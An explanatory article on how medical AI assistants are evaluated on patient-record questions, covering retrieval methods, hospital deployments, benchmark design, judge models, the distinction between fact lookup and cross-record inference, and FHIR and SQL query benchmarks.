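# Evaluating medical AI assistants on questions that need reasoning: combining patient records and counterfactual diagnosis

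## Patient records, medical assistants and the tests they are given

Medical AI assistants are programs that answer questions about health and, increasingly, about a particular patient. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to produce text in response to a request. Clinicians use them to review a patient's file before a visit or to draft a note, and patients use them to understand a test result. Some questions can be answered from a single sentence in the file. Others require the assistant to combine facts from several visits, or to work out which diagnosis would follow if one finding were different. Researchers try to score these kinds of question separately, because an assistant can reliably look up a stated fact and still make mistakes when it has to combine several.

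### What a health record holds

An electronic health record is the database in which a hospital or clinic keeps a patient's file. Some of it is stored in coded fields: a laboratory value with its unit and date, a prescription with its dose, a diagnosis from a standard list. A program can sort and filter these without interpreting any language. The rest is free text, such as admission notes, progress notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports. Most entries belong to an encounter, which is a single visit or hospital stay and the notes and results it produced. A person with a chronic illness has encounters with many clinicians, each of whom records what matters to their own specialty.

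Suppose a patient took lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and stopped because it caused a cough. The coded fields in the record contain the prescription and its end date, while the reason is in a clinic note, perhaps in half a sentence. A surgeon's admission note from two years later may include an old medication list that still shows the drug. Anyone who wants to know whether the patient could take a related drug needs the clinic note and has to recognise that the surgeon's list is out of date.

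Searching long patient records is laborious. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) drew on 68 patients at Stanford Health Care, with a median of 400 notes per patient (range 102 to 9,319). It included only adults with at least 100 notes before their latest hospital admission, so the median describes people with long histories, not the average patient.

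Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of their 33 billion words duplicated earlier documentation. Clinicians had copied from themselves and from other people about equally. Other estimates may not count both kinds of copying. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, for instance, defines redundancy as the share of a note's words that occur in the same order in the same author's previous note, which leaves out everything copied from a colleague.

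Copying lengthens the record and can also put old findings under a new date. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* describes how record software lets clinicians paste in earlier notes and import medication lists automatically, and how clinicians sometimes carry forward information that changes from visit to visit, such as the list of symptoms or the physical examination. A person or machine that reads the same sentence in ten notes cannot tell from any one of them when it was true.

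Some facts are missing from the record. Another hospital may have changed a treatment without sending its records, or the patient may not have mentioned something yet. Claudine Lott, a physician executive at the publisher Elsevier, spoke about this problem at a November 2026 conference covered in Health Data Management's *Elsevier reports high usefulness ratings for AI that searches charts* (2026).

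### How a language model gets at the record

A language model has no information about a particular patient until text from the record enters its context window, the text it can process at one time. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A thousand tokens are roughly 750 English words.

The simplest method is to fill the model's context window with the patient's notes, starting from the most recent. Cahoon and colleagues tested this method on nine models, along with a variant that stopped at 180,000 tokens so that the text would fit every model. The method takes little engineering and gives the model all the included text at once, but it leaves out older notes that don't fit. For 63 of the 508 questions in the Stanford test, the earliest fact needed for the answer was more than 180,000 tokens back in the record.

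A second method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches the record before the model answers. The search program ranks passages by how well they match the question and gives the model only the best ones. If it ranks by shared words, a question about a heart attack can miss a note that contains only "myocardial infarction". Dense retrieval avoids this by turning the question and each passage into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. Cahoon and colleagues limited the dense search to 50 documents, which kept the input near 50,000 tokens. The full notes of 65 of their 68 patients were longer than that. They estimate that the limit would cut the cost of running the whole test by 86% at the prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. However, the answer then depends on the ranking, because the model can't use a passage that the search leaves out.

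The model can also work as an agent. It writes a query, a program runs it on the record and returns the results, and the model then writes another query or composes its answer. It can therefore follow up on what it finds, for example by querying the record for a pathology report after reading a discharge summary that mentions a biopsy. Scout, an assistant that Duke University Health System runs inside its Epic record software, works this way across notes, laboratory results, medications and imaging reports, and links each claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a median response time of 39.9 seconds, with one task in ten taking more than two and a half minutes.

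A search loop can fail at more points. In May 2026 the Duke team found that one of Scout's search processes could fail partway through a task, after the software had checked that evidence was present, so the model could in principle have written an unsupported answer. They moved the check to just before the final answer. Cost also limits the search. Tasks that searched a patient's entire history had a median cost of $1.51, against $0.13 for tasks limited to the last 30 days, and between May and July 2026 Duke replaced the unlimited option with a two-year window. That presumably puts the oldest part of a long record out of Scout's reach. Cahoon and colleagues found that models left out relevant facts whichever method the models used, especially when the answer was spread across several places.

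### Who uses assistants that can see a record

Duke's figures on clinicians are the most detailed. Yeh and colleagues counted 2,635 users and 80,465 tasks between September 2025 and early August 2026. About two-thirds of those users began in the 29 days after July 9, 2026, when Duke opened Scout to 8,306 eligible accounts across its hospitals. Summarising or synthesising the record made up 40.4% of tasks and plain retrieval only 15.9%, so clinicians evidently do not use the tool mainly to look things up. Another 14.7% of tasks asked for an evaluation or for something to be worked out from the record; among registered nurses, the share was 43.4%. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, assigned these labels from the wording of each request, using a scheme developed by a physician. The labels therefore show what people wanted, but not how many separate facts each answer required.

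Other hospitals have similar tools. Stanford Medicine has ChatEHR, which Yeh and colleagues call the closest published counterpart to Scout. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a link between Epic records and the company's product for hospitals, with seven health systems as launch partners. One of its sample questions for clinicians, "What has changed since this patient's last visit?", takes more than one note to answer. Hospitals that do not want to send patient data outside can run open models on their own machines. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that several such models retrieved patient information accurately but also made clinically significant errors, and recommended them as support for clinicians, not as independent decision-makers.

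Since July 23, 2026, patients have had a comparable tool, Health in ChatGPT, which lets adults in the United States connect their medical records and Apple Health data to the chatbot. More than 300 million people a week already brought health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The records come from hospitals that use Epic or Oracle Health software and from One Medical and Function Health, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI's executives told reporters that they do not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment. The company also warns users that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, and gives the example of a medication that stays on the list after the patient has stopped taking it. Patients have to remember to correct such entries themselves,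 without the experience that may help a doctor spot them.

The operators' published results on quality are encouraging but limited. Before the wide launch at Duke, a randomised trial in seven specialties found that Scout cut the time per task by 37.6% with no loss of accuracy beyond the margin the researchers had set in advance. Physicians who rated ChatGPT's answers from connected records for OpenAI judged 99.1% of them safe, over 4,363 ratings. At four sites where 56 clinicians are trying an Elsevier assistant that searches both the chart and the medical literature, almost 98% of more than 1,500 evaluations rated it highly for usefulness. But Health Data Management points out that the Elsevier figures do not establish how often the system missed relevant information. Ratings in general have this limitation, because an answer that omits a decisive hospital admission from 2019 can look complete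 to anyone who has not gone through the chart. Finding such omissions requires a test with correct answers worked out in advance.

### Benchmarks, reference answers and judge models

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that researchers can compare systems on the same material. Each task normally has a reference answer, usually one that clinicians have checked, and researchers score the system's response against it. For multiple-choice questions, they only need to check whether the chosen letter matches.

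Free-text answers are harder to score, and their references are harder to write. For the Stanford benchmark, BRIE, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 675 questions that a doctor might have when admitting a patient, and answered them using facts from the patient's earlier notes. Fifteen physicians then checked the question-answer pairs, with two reviewing each pair, and the researchers kept 508. Even with a careful reference, a question may have more than one good answer, and a response that interprets the question in a different but reasonable way loses marks.

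Most researchers now score thousands of free-text responses with a judge model, a language model that compares each response with the reference answer. In BRIE, the judge breaks both texts into separate facts and computes fact recall, the share of the reference's facts that the response contains, and fact precision, the share of the response's facts that the reference contains. If a reference has five facts and a response has eight, four of which match, recall is 4/5, or 0.8, and precision is 4/8, or 0.5. Low recall means the response omitted facts, but low precision is more ambiguous, because the four extra facts may be inventions or true statements from the chart that the reference left out.

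The use of AI models as judges is disputed. A team that included the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann compared two specialist products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. JMIR reported that the team took 500 questions from two common benchmarks and had a panel of three AI models assess the answers. The general models did better. OpenEvidence called for a retraction. One of its objections, reproduced in Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, was that one of the two benchmarks, OpenAI's HealthBench, scores responses largely on arbitrary matters of style. OpenEvidence had an obvious motive to object, but its complaint identifies a real problem. When scoring involves more than matching the letters of multiple-choice answers, part of the score depends on the preferences of whoever wrote the criteria and on how the judge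 model applies them.

Benchmarks also differ in whether the system has to find the evidence. An evidence-supplied test gives the model every record it needs, so a failure cannot come from a missing record. If the system has to search for records itself, a wrong answer may come from the search or the reasoning, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### The perfect score on MedQA

For years, the standard test of medical ability in language models was the licensing exam. The best-known version is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the exam that doctors in the United States must pass. Scores on such questions rose quickly. ChatGPT came close to the pass mark of about 60% in late 2022, GPT-4 later answered 86% of about 1,300 exam-style questions correctly, and GPT-5 reached 97% in 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as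 company launches free explanation model*. The question sets differed, so these scores show a trend but not an exact rate of improvement.

In September 2026 OpenEvidence announced that its new model Darwin had answered all 660 MedQA questions in its evaluation correctly. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives the scores of the models it was compared with as 99.7% for Claude Fable 5, 99.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which correspond to two, five and six wrong answers. These gaps are too small to rank the four systems usefully, and a system with a perfect score cannot show further improvement on the test. Darwin still has room to improve on other tests. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* reported that it scored 72.8% on MedXpertQA, a set of harder, specialist-level questions,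 and 82.7% on HealthBench Professional, which consists of demanding health tasks.

Scores near 100% may also partly reflect memorized answers. According to Kucharski, OpenEvidence itself argued in its dispute with Oermann's team that general models had already seen common benchmark questions together with their answers. If so, this applies to every score in the table of MedQA results, and a high score no longer shows whether a model can work out an answer or has seen the question before.

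Even if a model earns every point honestly, MedQA tests only part of what a clinician does with a real chart. Each question describes a patient in a paragraph and offers a few possible answers. Many of these questions do require inference, for instance from findings to a disease and from the disease to a treatment. But the question writer has already picked out the relevant findings and dropped the outdated ones, which takes up much of a clinician's time with a real chart, and has guaranteed that one of the options is right. A single question also can't show whether the model would have changed its answer if one decisive finding had been different. Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a paediatrician who works with OpenAI, told reporters in July 2026 that models need testing on situations that are "ambiguous and messy and noisy and underspecified", and now also with the user's own records connected. TechTarget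 also quotes OpenEvidence's reservation that these benchmarks test the model alone, whereas in practice a physician uses its answer to reach a decision.

In April 2026, clinicians at Duke caught a kind of error that exam questions do not test for. While evaluating a discharge-summary task, they noticed that the model occasionally misinterpreted doses described in words in a note and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the mistake. Yeh and colleagues report that the team stopped the model from calculating doses and that Scout must now reproduce medication information word for word.

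## Telling fact lookup from inference

Duke's ban on dose calculations in Scout separates looking up a fact from inferring one. Benchmark designers have to make the same distinction for thousands of questions. They use different rules, and even doctors who apply the same rule often disagree about a particular question.

### Four questions about an invented patient

In an invented case, a woman's blood potassium rose from 4.4 mmol/L in March to 5.7 in July, when the upper limit of normal is usually a little above 5. Her family practice had started her on lisinopril in June. A heart clinic then added spironolactone, a diuretic, which only that clinic's notes mention. Both drugs can raise potassium because they weaken the hormone signal that makes the kidneys excrete it. A high level can disturb the heartbeat.

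When a doctor asks for the patient's latest potassium, the task is fact lookup, because a single dated field contains the answer, 5.7. The most likely mistake is to return the older value from March.

If the doctor asks whether the patient's potassium rose after June, the assistant has to find two values, check their dates and compare them. The comparison is simple, but nobody measured her potassium in June, so the record shows only that it was higher in July than in March. A careful assistant would point this out, because the rise could have begun before she started either drug.

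Explaining the rise is harder. The assistant has to find the lisinopril start date in one clinic's notes and the spironolactone in the other's, and know what both drugs do to potassium. No single note contains the answer, so this is cross-record inference. An assistant that could see only the family practice's chart would probably attribute the rise to lisinopril alone. That answer would look sensible, but a doctor who acted on it might stop lisinopril and leave the patient on spironolactone.

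Finally, the doctor might ask whether her potassium would have risen without the spironolactone. This question is counterfactual because it changes one fact about what happened and asks what would have followed. No note can contain the answer. Lisinopril can raise potassium on its own, so a reasonable reply is that the level would probably have risen less, with the amount depending on how well her kidneys work. Her doctors could learn more by stopping spironolactone and repeating the test. Even then, the reference answer would be a clinician's judgement, whereas the reference answer for her latest potassium is a number anyone can check.

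### Counting hops

Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, sorted questions about patient records into four levels by the number of hops they need. The questions came from MedAlign, a collection of requests that clinicians wrote about real Stanford records.

| Level | What the question requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieving one named fact | "What is the patient's current allergy list?" |
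| 2 | Combining two facts, checking a value against a threshold, or comparing two points in time | "Did the patient have an elevated WBC on admission?" |
| 3 | A chain of three steps, such as a lookup across different parts of the record, a calculation with dates, or applying a guideline to the patient | "Is this patient eligible for supplemental breast cancer screening based on current guidelines?" |
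| 4 | Bringing together four or more sources or periods, often in a written summary | "Summarize all specialist consultations and flag unresolved recommendations." |

Asking for the invented patient's latest potassium is a level 1 question, and asking whether it rose is level 2. Asking what explains the rise fits level 3, because the assistant must look in different parts of the record. But the labelling instructions put a question at level 4 if it draws on four or more record elements, time points or knowledge sources, and this one needs two potassium values and two prescriptions, even without counting pharmacology. The counterfactual question needs almost the same facts as the explanation, so it would fall at or near the same level. The scale is based on the number of steps and has no category for questions about something that did not happen.

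The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 313 questions before any model tried to answer them. Basu then checked the labels on a sample of 50 using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The sample was spread about evenly over four levels, so chance would give about 25% agreement. Claude repeated its own label for 84% of the sample on a second pass, so its kappa was (0.84 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.79. GPT-4o gave the same label as Claude for only 60%, a kappa of 0.464.

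Three specialists in internal medicine independently labelled the same 50 questions. Their pairwise kappas were 0.458, 0.413 and 0.589. The mean of 0.487 corresponds to two doctors choosing the same level for roughly six questions in ten. The doctors' majority label matched Claude's on 47 of the 50 questions, a kappa of 0.916, but its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.311. A majority vote can agree with a model better than the doctors agree with each other, because the vote cancels out one doctor's unusual reading. Still, the 47 matches are hard to reconcile with a later analysis in which Basu could use only 37 questions, because the doctors had no unambiguous majority on the rest. The moderate agreement between individual doctors is the safer guide to how well people can apply the scale.

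The doctors disagreed mostly about whether questions belonged in level 2 or level 3. In the white-cell example, one reader sees a single value to check against a threshold, while another sees three steps, which are finding the admission date, the count from that day, and the normal range. Neither is wrong, since the number of steps depends on how finely one divides the work. Differences between levels 1 and 4 are therefore more trustworthy than differences between levels 2 and 3, which also had the fewest questions in the final analysis (46 and 42, compared with 111 and 102 for levels 1 and 4).

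Levels 1 and 4 differ in more than the number of hops, however. At level 1, 97% of the questions required a fact, while at level 4, 77% required the model to generate something, usually a summary. Every model in the study was less accurate at level 4 than at level 1, but this comparison is partly between short answers and long ones. Basu tried to correct for this difference statistically.

A question can also take more work to answer from the record than its wording suggests. In the procedure Basu describes, the labelling model received the question and the rubric. A request for the current allergy list looks like level 1, but if three clinics keep separate lists, someone has to reconcile them. Basu suspects that some level 1 questions had reference answers that similarly gathered facts from several sections of the record.

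### Recall and reasoning in exam questions

Exam questions come without a patient chart to search, so researchers usually sort them by whether they test recall or reasoning. Much of this work builds on a specialist-level test, *MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025). *MedXpertQA* kept 2,455 of the 26,675 text questions it collected. It removed a question if any of several basic AI models answered it correctly four times out of four, and it increased the number of answer options to ten. It then divided the questions into a Reasoning set and an Understanding set.

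Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, used these labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. They call a question knowledge-heavy if it needs only one remembered fact, such as "Poisoning by which element causes blind staggers alkali disease in livestock?" They call it reasoning-heavy if it takes several inferences or a synthesis of findings. Their example is a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor and has contracted pupils and wheezing lungs. Choosing the treatment requires first inferring pesticide poisoning.

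The classifier matched the MedXpertQA labels on 81 of 100 held-out questions, about as often as two medically trained annotators agreed with each other (82 of the same 100). But a program that used only the question's word count matched the labels 72% of the time. Reasoning questions in the training set averaged 115 words and knowledge questions 64. To a fair extent, then, the labels separate long case descriptions from short questions.

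Thapa and colleagues ran the classifier over 11 benchmarks with 12,609 questions and found that 32.8% were reasoning-heavy. The share was 65.4% in MedQA and 8.5% in MedMCQA, a large set of medical entrance exam questions. All the general models they tested scored lower on the reasoning-heavy questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, got 77.0% of the knowledge-heavy questions right and 68.9% of the reasoning-heavy ones. HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model from 2024, got 56.9% and 44.8%.

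Much of o4-mini's gap comes from the choice of exams. MedXpertQA supplies 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions but only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones, and Zuo and colleagues filtered it to be difficult for AI models. o4-mini scored 44.0% on it overall. On the other ten benchmarks, o4-mini's published scores work out to about 81% on knowledge-heavy questions and 86% on reasoning-heavy ones. Leaving out MedXpertQA therefore reverses the gap for o4-mini, and it does the same for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

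Comparing questions within a single exam is fairer, and the results are mixed. On MedQA, o4-mini scored 94.8% on knowledge-heavy questions and 92.1% on reasoning-heavy ones, but on MedXpertQA it did slightly better on reasoning, with 45.0% against 41.7%. The gap can be large for a weaker model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, scored 70.7% on knowledge-heavy MedQA questions and 60.7% on reasoning-heavy ones when Thapa and colleagues told it to work step by step.

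The French benchmark MediQAl allows a similar comparison on a larger scale, with 32,603 questions from French medical exams. In *MediQAl*, Bazoge (2025) had GPT-4o label each question as Understanding or Reasoning. The instruction described reasoning questions as "complicated, reasoning-heavy questions", which left the criteria up to GPT-4o. A manual check of 858 questions found 72 (8.4%) mislabelled. That error rate is low, but the true rate may be higher, because a checker who sees a proposed label can accept a debatable one. Thapa and colleagues later compared GPT-4o's judgement with the MedXpertQA labels and found that they agreed on only 62% of their test questions, where guessing would give about 50%.

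Across 14 models, scores averaged 5.12 points lower on Reasoning questions than on Understanding questions. The gap was about 3.9 points on multiple-choice questions and 7.54 on open questions, where a judge model marked a short written answer. On questions with one correct option, o3 (OpenAI, 2025) scored 74.76% on Understanding and 70.63% on Reasoning, while the older GPT-4o scored 65.0% and 54.59%. On multiple-choice questions, the average gap for models trained to reason at length before answering was less than half that of the other models. On open questions, the gaps were almost the same, at 7.29 points for the models trained to reason and 7.79 for the others.

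Among the open questions, reference answers to the reasoning questions averaged 40 words, compared with 25 for the understanding questions, so an answer had more content to match. Among the multiple-choice questions with a single correct option, 83% of the reasoning questions came with a clinical scenario, compared with 19% of the others. Longer answers and clinical scenarios may be part of what makes reasoning hard, since a doctor also has to read a long story and give a full answer. But these differences mean that the whole gap in scores can't be attributed to inference.

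Scores for newer models support the same caution. *From Small to Large* (2026) covers models in use in November 2026, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus. Their accuracy on the MedBullets benchmark ranged from 57.4% to 89.1%. Thapa and colleagues' classifier rates 97.7% of that benchmark as reasoning-heavy. Every model did worse on MedBullets than on MedQA, by an average of 7.7 points for the six larger models and 12.3 for the six smaller ones. But about two-thirds of MedQA's questions are also reasoning-heavy, so some of the drop probably comes from MedBullets being harder in other ways.

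Improvements from one model to the next are just as hard to interpret. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports that GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 26.33 points on the Reasoning questions of MedXpertQA and by 25.30 on the Understanding questions, and cites this as a sign of better multi-step inference. The one-point difference between those gains is weak support, because a model with more medical knowledge would improve on both sets. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (2025) found a larger gap for the same models, with gains of 34 points on Reasoning and 26 on Understanding. That fits the claim better, but the two results suggest that the gap between the gains depends on how a team runs the test.

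### Hard cases

Patient records make it hard to decide what counts as an answer, a problem that exams mostly avoid. For *Annotating Electronic Medical Records for Question Answering* (Raghavan, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2018), medical students wrote questions about real records and marked the passages that answered them. In early trials, one annotator inferred hypertension from two raised blood pressure readings taken weeks apart, while another accepted the diagnosis only if a clinician had written it down. Annotators also disagreed when a chart didn't mention a CPAP machine, a breathing device for sleep apnoea. One answered that the patient did not use the device, and another treated the question as unanswerable.

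If fact lookup means answering from something the record states outright, hypertension in this patient is an inference, because the record contains blood pressure readings but no diagnosis. The reference answer is harder to choose. "No recorded diagnosis" would penalise an assistant that reasoned like a clinician, and "yes" would penalise one that kept strictly to the chart. The most useful reply would give the two readings with their dates and say that no diagnosis is recorded, but a scorer who can mark answers only right or wrong has no good way to reward it.

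Clearer instructions improved agreement between annotators. In the first trial, the kappa was 0.36. It rose to 0.54 after Raghavan and colleagues defined more precisely what counted as an answer and stopped people from answering questions they had written. It reached 0.71 after further changes, chiefly a requirement to read every note in order. Before that, annotators had searched the chart in their own ways, and some apparent disagreements arose because one annotator had missed an answer.

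Raghavan and colleagues separated stated answers from two types of inferred answers. If a problem list has "Insomnia" with trazodone beside it, the reason for the drug is stated. "Tobacco Use: Quit" implies, by ordinary logic, that the patient does not smoke now. The entry "G8P3325" shows that a woman has been pregnant, but only to a reader who knows that G8 is obstetric shorthand for eight pregnancies. A program could find each of these answers with one search because each comes from a single entry in the record, but the last two also require inference.

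This kind of inference can also go wrong. The annotators accepted a metformin prescription as evidence of diabetes, reasoning that doctors use the drug specifically for that disease. But doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, so the prescription makes diabetes likely but not certain. An assistant that answers "yes" may be presenting a probable conclusion as a recorded diagnosis. This error is more dangerous than a failed lookup because the prescription is in the chart, so a quick check will seem to confirm the answer.

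A question that takes few hops can still be hard. The livestock question takes only one, but it depends on rare knowledge, and most doctors would probably miss it. Listing every emergency visit in four years, with dates and reasons, takes many retrievals but hardly any medical judgement, and a careful clerk could do it. Because the hop scale puts the listing task at the top and the livestock question at the bottom, a high score on level 4 is not in itself evidence of clinical reasoning.

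The labels for exam questions have the opposite weakness, because a long story can surround a question of plain recall. Thapa and colleagues give the example of a 47-year-old woman with thirst, frequent urination, high blood pressure and a glucose of 215 mg/dL. After a paragraph of findings, the question is which test would screen her for kidney disease. The expert labelled it knowledge-heavy, and the classifier labelled it reasoning-heavy. Once a reader has recognised diabetes, the answer (the ratio of albumin to creatinine in the urine) is a standard fact. But the vignette never names the disease, so the reader has to infer it. An experienced doctor does this so automatically that they may not notice it, while a student has to work it out.

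Whether a question requires inference depends partly on who is answering. Language models are trained on far more text than any student reads, so a step that a clinician counts as reasoning may be recall for a model whose training data included many similar cases. Human labels are therefore only an indirect guide to how a model reaches its answer.

### What an average score covers

Even with perfect labels, an average score depends on how many questions of each kind the test contains. Suppose a model answers 95% of lookups and 60% of cross-record questions correctly. It would score 91.5% on a test in which 90% of the questions are lookups, but 77.5% in a clinic where half the questions need cross-record inference. This problem arises in practice, since plain retrieval made up less than a sixth of what Duke's clinicians asked of Scout.

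In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues at Apple profiled 18,707 consumer queries from six public benchmarks. The queries included search-engine questions, posts to medical forums, simulated conversations from HealthBench and data from fitness trackers. GPT-5.2 tagged most of them on 16 features, such as the patient's age group and whether the text contained test results, and a rule-based program tagged the fitness-tracker queries. Two physicians reviewed a sample of 80 queries and considered 97% of the tags reasonable.

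Text copied from a health record, such as a discharge summary or a pathology report, appeared in 110 queries (0.6%). Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% and imaging reports in 3.8%. About 42% of the queries had some objective data, but much of it was step counts, sleep logs and similar readings from wearable devices. The queries that combined several kinds of data came almost entirely from one set of forum posts, in which patients had already picked out and retold what they thought was relevant. The tests rarely required a model to pick out the relevant data itself.

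There are so few queries of this type that they barely affect the average. A model that got 90% of all the other queries right and failed all 110 of these would still average 89.5%. Reporting these queries separately would help only a little, because 110 questions give a rough estimate. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 7.5 points either way.

Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the evidence is missing, not that models do worse on copied records. Their count leaves out tests built for clinicians, such as BRIE and MedAlign, which use real charts throughout. The count is directly relevant to products such as Health in ChatGPT, whose users can now connect the kind of records that the six consumer benchmarks almost never include.

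The researchers propose that every health benchmark should publish a profile of its queries, much as a clinical trial reports who took part. That would expose the shortage of records and test results. But none of their 16 features measures how many facts an answer must combine, so a benchmark full of laboratory reports could have an excellent profile and still consist entirely of lookups.

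## Querying record systems and carrying out clinical tasks

An assistant that works as an agent can answer some questions from a record's coded fields alone, and some assistants can also write to the record, for example to order a test. A wrong query is often harder to notice than a wrong summary because the reader usually sees only the number, date or list it returns.

### How a question becomes a query

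Analysts inside a hospital usually search its database in SQL, a language for selecting, joining and counting rows in tables. Outside software more often uses FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a data standard that the major record vendors support. FHIR divides a record into small linked units called resources, each holding, for example, a laboratory result, a prescription or a hospital stay. A program requests the resources it needs by type, patient, code and date.

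Suppose a doctor wants to know whether the invented patient's potassium rose after she started lisinopril in June. The assistant has to find the laboratory's code for the potassium test, filter her results by that code, choose a date range, sort the results, and compare the last value before June with the first one after it. If the date range starts on June 1, the search leaves out the March result of 4.4 and returns only the July result of 5.7. If the heart clinic files its potassium tests under a different code, the search misses them. Neither mistake produces an error message, because the query is valid. If the doctor asks how often her potassium was high, the assistant also has to aggregate, which means counting or averaging the filtered results.

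*FHIRPath-QA* (Frew, Bheda and Tripp, 2026) includes queries that went wrong in this way on real, de-identified records. One task was to find the last time a patient was prescribed an intravenous drug before the end of the previous year. The dataset's creators had moved all dates into the future to protect privacy, so "today" was September 2, 2137, and the search should have stopped at December 31, 2136. A version of GPT-4.1 nano that the researchers had trained on similar questions wrote a query that was correct except that it stopped at December 31, 2137. It returned September 2, 2137 instead of December 14, 2136. Both dates are plausible, and nothing in the output would make a doctor suspicious.

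Wrong date filters accounted for up to 30% of the errors of some trained models. Some of these errors depend on how the date range is interpreted. For a question about events "since 10 years ago", the reference query counted from January 1 of that year, while GPT-4.1 mini counted from the exact day ten years earlier, which is arguably the more natural reading. Both queries found one event, so the answers matched.

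### Searching one patient's record

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) adapted 2,931 questions that originally came from hospital staff, each about a single patient. The average record had about 9,000 resources and came to 3 million tokens, which was too long for the models to read whole, so they had to search it. The best combination, OpenAI's o4-mini (2025) working in several steps with a tool for running code, answered 50.0% of the questions correctly.

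Four in five questions depended on at most two resources, so much of the difficulty was probably in finding the right entries among thousands. For about 24% of the questions, the correct answer was that the record had no matching data, so a model that always reports a finding would get these wrong. Lee and colleagues also limited every model to 32,000 tokens of context, which is far less than many current products allow and may have lowered the scores.

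Patients and clinicians often phrase the same question differently. Frew and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 61 question templates in both styles, then filled them in from the records of 100 patients. They compared a method in which the model read resources that a program had retrieved from the record with one in which the model wrote a query and a program ran it. The queries were in FHIRPath, a language for extracting values from FHIR data. The query method used far fewer tokens, about 1,600 per question with o4-mini compared with about 630,000 for retrieved resources.

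Most of the untrained models scored about the same on clinician-worded and patient-worded questions. With retrieved resources, GPT-4.1 mini got 42% of the clinician-worded questions right and 41% of the patient-worded ones, although GPT-4o mini fell from 24% to 15%. With queries, the models did slightly better on patient wording (o4-mini scored 38%, compared with 35% on clinician wording). Training on thousands of example queries raised the scores sharply, and the models then did better on clinician wording. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini each reached 73% on clinician wording and 66% on patient wording.

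The test had only 181 clinician-worded questions and 92 patient-worded ones, so a gap of seven points could be due to chance. Ambiguous wording by patients is also a plausible cause. A patient who asks how often "I took" potassium chloride may mean a prescription or a dose that a nurse gave in hospital, and FHIR keeps these in different types of resource. A clinician would probably have written "prescribed" or "administered". One trained model searched the prescriptions and answered zero, while the reference answer was one dose given in hospital.

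### Counting across a population

Lee and colleagues left out questions about groups of patients because fetching so many records through FHIR would have taken up most of the running time. *EHR-Complex* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes them. It uses a SQL version of MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from about 365,000 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A model can run SQL or Python code up to 50 times per question, and its final answer must match the reference exactly. The test set has 1,760 questions about one patient and 2,155 about a population. They cover six "clinical intents": demographics and hospital transfers, vital signs, medications, billing, laboratory tests, and diagnoses and procedures.

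To create the questions, the researchers traced chains of linked events in patients' records, such as a diagnosis at one admission and a laboratory test at a later one. Language models turned the chains into SQL queries, and the researchers kept the queries that ran and returned a definite answer. This method guarantees a checkable answer, but it produces questions that few clinicians would ask, such as the average time from an admission with high cholesterol and a count of basophils (a type of white blood cell) to a later admission with a cholesterol ratio test.

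The table gives the share of questions that six models answered correctly, averaged over the six areas.

| Model | One patient | Population |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Kimi-K2.5 (early 2026) | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (early 2026) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort (March 2026) | 0.85 | 0.45 |

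These averages weight every area equally, although billing, the easiest area for population questions, has only 40 such questions. If every question counts equally, Kimi-K2.5's average falls from 0.86 to 0.37.

The drop on population questions is weak evidence about how well an assistant can piece together one person's history, because these questions require a different skill. To explain the invented patient's potassium, an assistant has to judge how different kinds of facts fit together in her case. Counting the patients who had a certain diagnosis at their first admission and a microbiology test at the next requires no judgement about any individual patient. The assistant instead has to write a rule that holds for everyone in the database and decide whether to count patients, admissions or tests, which is closer to a data analyst's work than a clinician's.

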